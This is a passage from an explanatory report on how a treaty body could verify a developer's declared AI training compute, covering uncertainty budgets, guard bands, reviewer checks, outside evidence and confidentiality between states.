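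The United States planned to test at design yields up to 150 kilotons, without a guard band, and Scowcroft told the US ambassador not to commit to a size for a "slight" breach. A compute treaty has less need for a slight-breach clause because a training run adds operations over weeks and the developer can stop it, whereas an explosion releases its energy at once. The clause might still be useful if someone discovered a logging error after training, but it should state the largest excess it covers.

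#### A budget for the planned run

The European Commission already expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers first give notice when they commit their chips, typically three to four weeks before training, and send updates after training and when the model is final. Under a ban, the first notice should instead be a request for approval with a full uncertainty budget.

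A planned budget includes uncertainty about how much compute the developer will use and how accurately it will measure that amount. The developer can remove much of the uncertainty about use by committing to a cap. The table shows the effect of capping fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at a measured 0.9×10^24 FLOP.

| Planned line (hypothetical), in 10^24 FLOP | Estimate | Standard uncertainty, no cap | Standard uncertainty, with cap |
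|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Repeated work | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic data | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| **Total** | **9.1** | **0.58** | **0.41** |
| **Upper bound** | | **10.1** | **9.8** |

The plan passes a 95% test only with the cap, because the engineers don't know how much reinforcement learning the model will need. With the cap, the only uncertainty left in the reinforcement learning line is in measuring the 0.9×10^24. The other uncertainties are at least as large as those in the final budget, because the developer can't yet know how often the chips will fail or exactly how long the documents will be.

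#### When to stop pre-training

Pre-training has to end early enough to leave room for the later stages:

highest pre-training total = limit − guard band − all other lines

With good records, this is (10 − 0.57 − 1.5)×10^24, or 7.9×10^24 FLOP, so the developer can complete the planned 7.6×10^24. With the damaged log, it is 7.1×10^24, so the developer would have to skip about half of the long documents that make up the last two trillion tokens, or give up some reinforcement learning.

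As logs arrive, the developer replaces forecasts with measurements and recalculates the total. Suppose that after 18 trillion tokens, repeated work is on track to reach 0.4×10^24 instead of 0.2×10^24, and the engineers want to raise the cap on later training to 1.1×10^24. The forecast total would then be 9.5×10^24, slightly above the highest acceptable estimate of 9.4×10^24. The engineers could keep the higher cap only by cutting about 0.1×10^24 elsewhere, for example by training on 0.2 trillion fewer long-document tokens.

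These updates have to be frequent. The hypothetical cluster performs about 0.28×10^24 FLOP a day, so in a week it could perform more than twice the margin between the declared total and the limit. With daily updates, it could still use up almost a third of that margin before anyone noticed a problem. An automatic stop at a set number of training steps would be safer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that attach to each intermediate result a record of the operations used to produce it. Adding up these records would give the total compute used to produce a set of parameters, provided the system avoided counting the same work twice.

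Late in a run, a developer that has spent most of its money will be tempted to choose more favourable assumptions. The treaty could require it to set its formulas, ranges and confidence level before training and to explain any later change. New measurements would still replace old forecasts, but the developer couldn't lower its confidence level from 95% to 90% just because the model was almost finished.

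The guard band also limits updates after release. At 0.1×10^24 FLOP a month, the hypothetical model would reach the highest acceptable estimate of 9.4×10^24 after about three months, well before it reached the limit itself. A developer that wants to update its model for a year would need to reserve 1.2×10^24 FLOP and release the model at no more than 8.2×10^24.

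## How reviewers can check a declaration

A guard band works only if the developer has stated both its estimate and its uncertainty fairly, so reviewers from the treaty body have to test both. The hypothetical developer's estimate is 9.1×10^24 FLOP, with a standard uncertainty of 0.35×10^24 FLOP. Most of the evidence reviewers need is already in the developer's files, but some has to come from elsewhere, because a developer that wanted to mislead them would control those files.

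### The counting rule and the arithmetic

Reviewers should start with the counting rule, because precise logs don't help if the developer added up the wrong things. They confirm which version of the rule the developer followed, which model and date the total covers, and what it leaves out. They also ask for the scheduler's list of every job in the project, including any the developer thinks don't count. An abandoned run of 0.9×10^24 FLOP would appear there even if nobody had entered it in the budget. A large job that belongs to no declared model is a warning sign.

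Next, reviewers redo the arithmetic from the inputs, which is quick if the developer provides a spreadsheet with working formulas. Mistakes in the uncertainties are easier to miss than mistakes in the total. For example, someone who divides the half-width of a flat range by 3 instead of √3 makes that uncertainty 42% too small, but the total still looks right.

If a developer files a plan before training, reviewers can compare the result with it. For the EU's notification duty, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers submit the chips assigned to each stage, the expected utilization and number format, the estimation method with its assumptions, the shortest and longest planned durations, and a timeline. If the hypothetical developer had planned 28 days of pre-training and the cluster ran for 33, the extra five days could account for 1.4×10^24 FLOP, and the developer should be able to explain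 what happened on those days.

### Records for each line

Reviewers have limited time, so they should begin with pre-training, where the smallest relative error would use up the gap to the limit.

| Line | Records to ask for | Signs that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, from the design | model configuration, log of steps and batch sizes, sample of document lengths, counter output with its list of unsupported operations | steps times batch size doesn't give the declared tokens |
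| Pre-training, from hardware | scheduler log, invoices, utilization readings with their formula and peak | more than about 74% of an H100's published 16-bit peak, which the chip can't sustain |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | separate counts of generated and training tokens, rollout lengths for every week | one token count used for both, or lengths from the first weeks only |
| Synthetic data | tokens read and written in each generation job, name of the teacher, share of output kept | almost no rejected output although the developer filtered for quality |
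| Repeated work | restart log, list of checkpoints, step numbers | many restarts but hardly any repeated steps, or "repeats" that used new data |

After checking the separate lines, reviewers compare the two estimates of pre-training compute. They first have to find out where the utilization figure came from, because an estimate that uses model FLOP utilization only repeats the architecture-based one. If the figure came from counters on the chips, a gap between the estimates of more than about two standard uncertainties needs an explanation. The average 1.4-fold difference that Erben and colleagues found for 23 models doesn't justify such a gap, because it partly reflects what outsiders don't know.

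### Evidence from outside the developer

Erben and colleagues point out that comparing a developer's figures with one another can't expose fraud, because the developer supplies all of them. A developer that invents a token count can also invent chip-hours to match. Outside sources are harder for the developer to alter, although each one constrains only part of the calculation.

Cloud companies already record who rented which machines and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that would use allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics to add up the compute a cloud company has provided to each customer. This total is an upper bound on the customer's training compute, because customers also use rented chips for other work and leave some idle. If the hypothetical developer's invoices cover 8,704 H100s for 28 days, those chips could have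 done at most 15.4×10^24 FLOP at the highest speed an H100 can sustain. That is well over the limit, so the invoices can't establish that the model stayed under it, but reviewers can use them to detect whether the developer declared too few chip-hours.

These records are less useful when the developer owns its data centre or belongs to the same group as the cloud company. Access can also be a legal problem. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest the EU might begin with a voluntary scheme in which developers request the records themselves. A treaty could make access a condition of approval.

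**Energy use** mainly tests the chip-hours. Suppose the hypothetical data centre's meter recorded 6.6 million kWh over the 28 days, and each H100, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws between 1.1 and 1.3 kW. The chip-hours then lie between 5.1 and 6.0 million, which fits the declared 5.5 million. This check would reveal an extra week of training but not an extra day, which would add 0.28×10^24 FLOP, almost a third of the gap.

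**Chip registers** list who owns how many AI chips and where. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on tracking chips to verify its training limits. Reviewers can use a register to calculate the most computing the chips could have done, though not what they actually did, and to find clusters missing from the declaration. The register has to include fairly small clusters. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, but the hypothetical developer's 8,192 H100s reach only a twelfth of that.

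None of these sources would necessarily reveal a run that a developer kept out of its books and carried out on unregistered machines. An employee might know about it, so Erben and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers at developers and cloud companies.

### Estimating operations from power readings

Ideally, reviewers would measure the operations directly, without seeing the developer's code. A 2026 experiment tested this approach on two Nvidia V100 chips, which date from 2017. The researcher wrote programs that imitate the training of small language models and varied the models' width and depth, the text length and the batch size. Three of the 91 configurations left the chips idle too often, so the researcher used the other 88, running each ten times and recording the chips' power draw, memory activity and the data passing between them. PyTorch's operation counter provided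 the correct operation counts for comparison.

In each of 200 random splits, the researcher calibrated an estimator on two thirds of the workloads and tested it on the rest. A linear formula using all three signals had a median error of 15.1% on the held-out workloads. Using power alone reduced this to 12.9%, so including the other two signals had made the formula less accurate. A small neural network that used all the signals and each workload's duration had a median error of 10.4%. The median error rose to about 25% when the researcher altered workloads to mislead the estimator.

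A median error of 10.4% is too large for the hypothetical case, where the declared total is 9% below the limit, because half of the errors were larger than the median. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard uncertainty is about 15%, or 1.4×10^24 FLOP, four times the uncertainty in the developer's own budget. A model that took 10.2×10^24 FLOP would appear to have taken 9.1×10^24 if the estimate was too low by the median error. Measuring for longer may not help much. If each kind of workload has its own typical error, that error persists for weeks in a training run that repeats the same step.

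It is also unclear whether the result holds for a large modern cluster. The experiment used two chips, so it didn't test the effects of a network of thousands of machines or a slow server that makes the others wait. It used only a 16-bit format, and the V100 can't train in the 8-bit and 4-bit formats of newer chips, and those formats use less energy per operation. The programs processed random tokens, although the values in the matrices can affect power draw. The readings came from the chips' own sensors, which a suspicious reviewer might not accept. Newer chips still need to be tested and could give better or worse results.

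Reviewers could still use this method to catch big mistakes. If an official had mistakenly used the 8-bit peak and calculated 15.7×10^24 FLOP for pre-training instead of 7.8×10^24, even an estimate with 15% uncertainty would show which figure was right.

Reviewers would probably do much better if they could calibrate the power readings on the developer's own model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden computation on A100 chips, but that rerunning declared work, together with other restrictions, can lower the limit to 5.9% of the machines' capacity. For the hypothetical cluster, which had a capacity of 19.6×10^24 FLOP over 28 days, that is 1.2×10^24 FLOP, so even the best case leaves room to hide more than the gap of 0.9×10^24 FLOP.

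### Telling training from other work

A simpler task is to check whether chips were training a model at all. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine built-in measurements, read once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, using up to eight chips per run. The runs included training, the use of finished models, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, though it did worse on some disguised workloads.

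The classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other workloads as training, which matters when training is rare. If a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs and 100 of them are training, the classifier would flag about 99 of the training jobs and about 303 of the others, so about three quarters of the flags would be false alarms. Reviewers could avoid most of these by looking only at very large jobs.

Reviewers could use the classifier to compare the dates and machines in the declaration with the periods when the chips were training, but it can't confirm the figure of 9.1×10^24 FLOP because it doesn't estimate the number of operations. It would also cover only part of the total. The hypothetical developer used 0.76×10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data and rollouts, which a classifier like this one would classify as ordinary use of a model. Reviewers still need token counts for that work.

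Who takes the readings also matters. A cloud company can take them from machines its customer rents. A developer that owns its machines also controls the software that reports the measurements, and Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware would prevent tampering.

### Sampling records, checkpoints and reruns

Reviewers can't read every log entry, so they draw a sample. They should choose it themselves, at random, after the developer has handed over the full list, and include entries from every week. For reinforcement learning, they could measure the length of 400 stored rollouts. Even if the lengths vary so much that their standard deviation equals their average, the standard uncertainty of the average is 5%. The hypothetical developer's figure was 14%, because it knew the lengths for only some weeks. The sample would reduce the uncertainty of the whole reinforcement learning line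 from 20% to about 14%.

Saved checkpoints are the best record of pre-training. The dimensions of the stored matrices give the exact parameter count, which would show whether the developer's 60 billion includes the input table. A checkpoint normally also contains the step number and the position in the data. Checkpoints can't rule out other work, such as a discarded branch with its own files, so they support a minimum for total compute but not a maximum.

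A rerun tests whether the recorded training leads from one checkpoint to the next. Reviewers load the earlier checkpoint, process the recorded data with the recorded program, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. Small differences are normal because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding.

Suppose the hypothetical run had 400,000 steps and a checkpoint every 500 steps. That makes 800 segments, each taking the full cluster about 50 minutes. If the records for a tenth of the segments were false, rerunning 30 segments chosen at random would have a 96% chance of including at least one with false records. The reruns would occupy the cluster for about 25 hours and use 0.29×10^24 FLOP, which the treaty should exempt from the model's total.

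Checking the operations per token takes much less effort. Steps with the same batch size and document lengths require almost the same number of operations, so reviewers need to rerun only a few steps from each phase of the run. Each step takes about six seconds, so most of the effort goes into loading the checkpoint. Running an operation counter and a power meter at the same time would give reviewers the energy per operation for this model and cluster.

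Reviewers who rerun a computation need to know that the data and program are the originals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what enters and leaves a cluster as raw evidence for later checks. The proposal explicitly doesn't address undeclared computers, so it would complement a chip register but couldn't replace it.

### Writing the findings

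The report on a declaration should keep errors, missing evidence and suspected falsehoods apart, because each calls for a different response.

Reviewers can correct an error when they know its size. Suppose they discover that the hypothetical developer's token count leaves out 0.2 trillion tokens from the first week. They add 0.07×10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 9.2×10^24. The upper bound stays at about 9.7×10^24, and the model still passes.

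Missing evidence changes the uncertainty, and sometimes the estimate too. The developer deleted its rejected synthetic data and assumed it had contained at most 1 trillion tokens. Suppose the reviewers find nothing to support that maximum and think 2 trillion is equally plausible. The synthetic-data line then rises from 0.4 to 0.6×10^24 FLOP, and its standard uncertainty from 0.16 to 0.29×10^24. Together with the corrected token count, this gives a total of 9.4×10^24 and an upper bound of 10.1×10^24. The model goes on hold, although nobody has shown that it broke the limit. Neither finding alone would have led to a hold, since the wider range by itself gives an upper bound just under 10×10^24.

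A suspected falsehood is a contradiction that an honest mistake doesn't easily explain. For example, the developer's log might list the chips as switched off on days when the cloud company's records show them working at full power. Reviewers should describe the contradiction, ask the developer for an explanation and pass the case to investigators if they don't get a convincing one. They shouldn't widen the ± figure to cover the contradiction, because that figure is only for honest uncertainty.

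Reviewers can also check whether the mistakes tend to favour the developer. Honest mistakes should raise the total about as often as they lower it, so chance alone would make nine or more out of ten independent mistakes favour the developer only about 1% of the time. Such a pattern justifies a larger sample, but it doesn't prove intent, because people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

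### Audits of a whole company's compute

A review of one model can miss work that the developer never connected with that model. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed audits that cover all of a company's computing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among research, customers and other uses, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would check that the compute they can see matches the company's account of it, and that the company has no compute they can't see.

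*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its compute use so that reviewers can check it. The company would log the chip-hours of every job, along with the type of chip, the period, the user and, depending on the kind of work, the model and data. It would then sort the jobs by whether they help improve AI capabilities, and estimate how much of its compute was idle. In the example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. The company might publish this breakdown every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the research it had classified as not improving capabilities.

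Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead the auditors. This is an argument about what could be possible, not a trial result. The 6% also can't be compared directly with the hypothetical developer's 9% gap, because it refers to audits of how a company divides up its chip-hours, not to the number of operations behind one model. If a company has 100,000 H100s and 6% of all its chip-hours over 28 days are in the wrong category, the error is 4 million chip-hours, or 5.7×10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization, which is more than six times the gap.

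The proposal would also help a compute treaty because its log records whether a model's answers to customers are later used in training, which developers need to know to count those answers properly. A complete list of jobs would also make it much harder to overlook an abandoned run. Because a disclosure covers a period and a declaration covers a model, linking them would require each job to name every model it contributed to. In the newsletter version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

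### Protecting trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to resist some of these requests, since the most useful records are often the most revealing.

| Record | What it can reveal | How to reduce exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and energy totals | size of the cluster, spending | totals for the whole run |
| Scheduler log | number and timing of experiments | job numbers instead of names |
| Token counts | active parameters, if the compute is also known | on-site reading |
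| Configuration and operation-counter output | layers, widths, number of experts | on-site reading |
| Training documents and rollouts | data sources and training methods | reviewers take away only the lengths |
| Checkpoints | the entire model | reruns on the developer's own machines |

Even a short public summary can reveal more than the developer intends. If the hypothetical developer published its pre-training compute and its token count, anyone could divide 7.6×10^24 by 6 × (20×10^12) and get 63 billion active parameters, close to the true 60 billion. The public declaration could therefore contain only the total, its uncertainty and the version of the counting rule, while the treaty body receives the separate line items in confidence.

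For the most sensitive records, reviewers could work on the developer's premises, using a computer without a network connection. They would read the configuration, recalculate the line and leave with a statement such as "pre-training confirmed to within 3%". This protects the design reasonably well, but the reviewers will remember some of what they read, so the parties would need rules on who may review and where reviewers may work afterwards.

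Reviewers can usually check the declared figure and its uncertainty using daily averages of utilization, which lose little accuracy because readings taken a minute apart are so similar. But daily averages can conceal an invented entry, so the developer could also give the treaty body a digital fingerprint of the complete log. This is a short code that would change if anyone edited a single entry, but that nobody could use to reconstruct the log. Reviewers would later pick a few days at random, read the full entries on site and check them against the fingerprint.

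Measurements from chips can reveal sensitive information about a model, even though they don't directly contain its parameters or data. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier research in which magnetic readings from a chip's power cable revealed the structure of a neural network. Reviewers should take these measurements no more often than they need to.

### What the United States and China might accept

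Confidentiality is hardest to arrange between rival states, which would worry about espionage as well as trade secrets. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper with Chinese and American authors, covers oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. For a compute declaration, these would roughly correspond to inspectors who read logs, cryptographic evidence that a computation took place, and measurements from chips or data centres. Shih and colleagues don't claim that both governments would accept any of these methods today. Some are more mature than others, and finding practical arrangements will take more research, testing and talks with authorities and companies.

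Broad goals can be turned into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "Model M took less than 10^25 FLOP under rule R" is narrower than a promise to develop AI responsibly. A reviewer can test it without learning what the model can do or how the developer plans to use it.

Official cooperation between the US and China is still far from inspections. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive verification. The article considers limits on computing more promising, because data centres and their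 power supplies are visible and an agreement could require the centres to produce usage logs.

Records that don't depend on trust have some support in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that developers shouldn't be the only ones to hold the records of what their models do, and that cryptography can prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. Fingerprinted logs would fit that description. Both countries would probably find them easier to accept than foreign inspectors with access to checkpoints, at least at first. But they would be weaker evidence, because a fingerprint shows that nobody changed a log afterwards, not that the log was true when the developer wrote it.

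The two sides could start with open models, which would let them test the whole procedure without exposing secrets. Switzerland's public Alps cluster, for example, has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and trains Apertus, a model with public parameters and training data. Reviewers from both countries could check the same declaration separately, then compare their totals, their uncertainties and the records they requested. Power meters on such a run would also show whether the 10.4% figure from two V100s also applies to thousands of newer chips.
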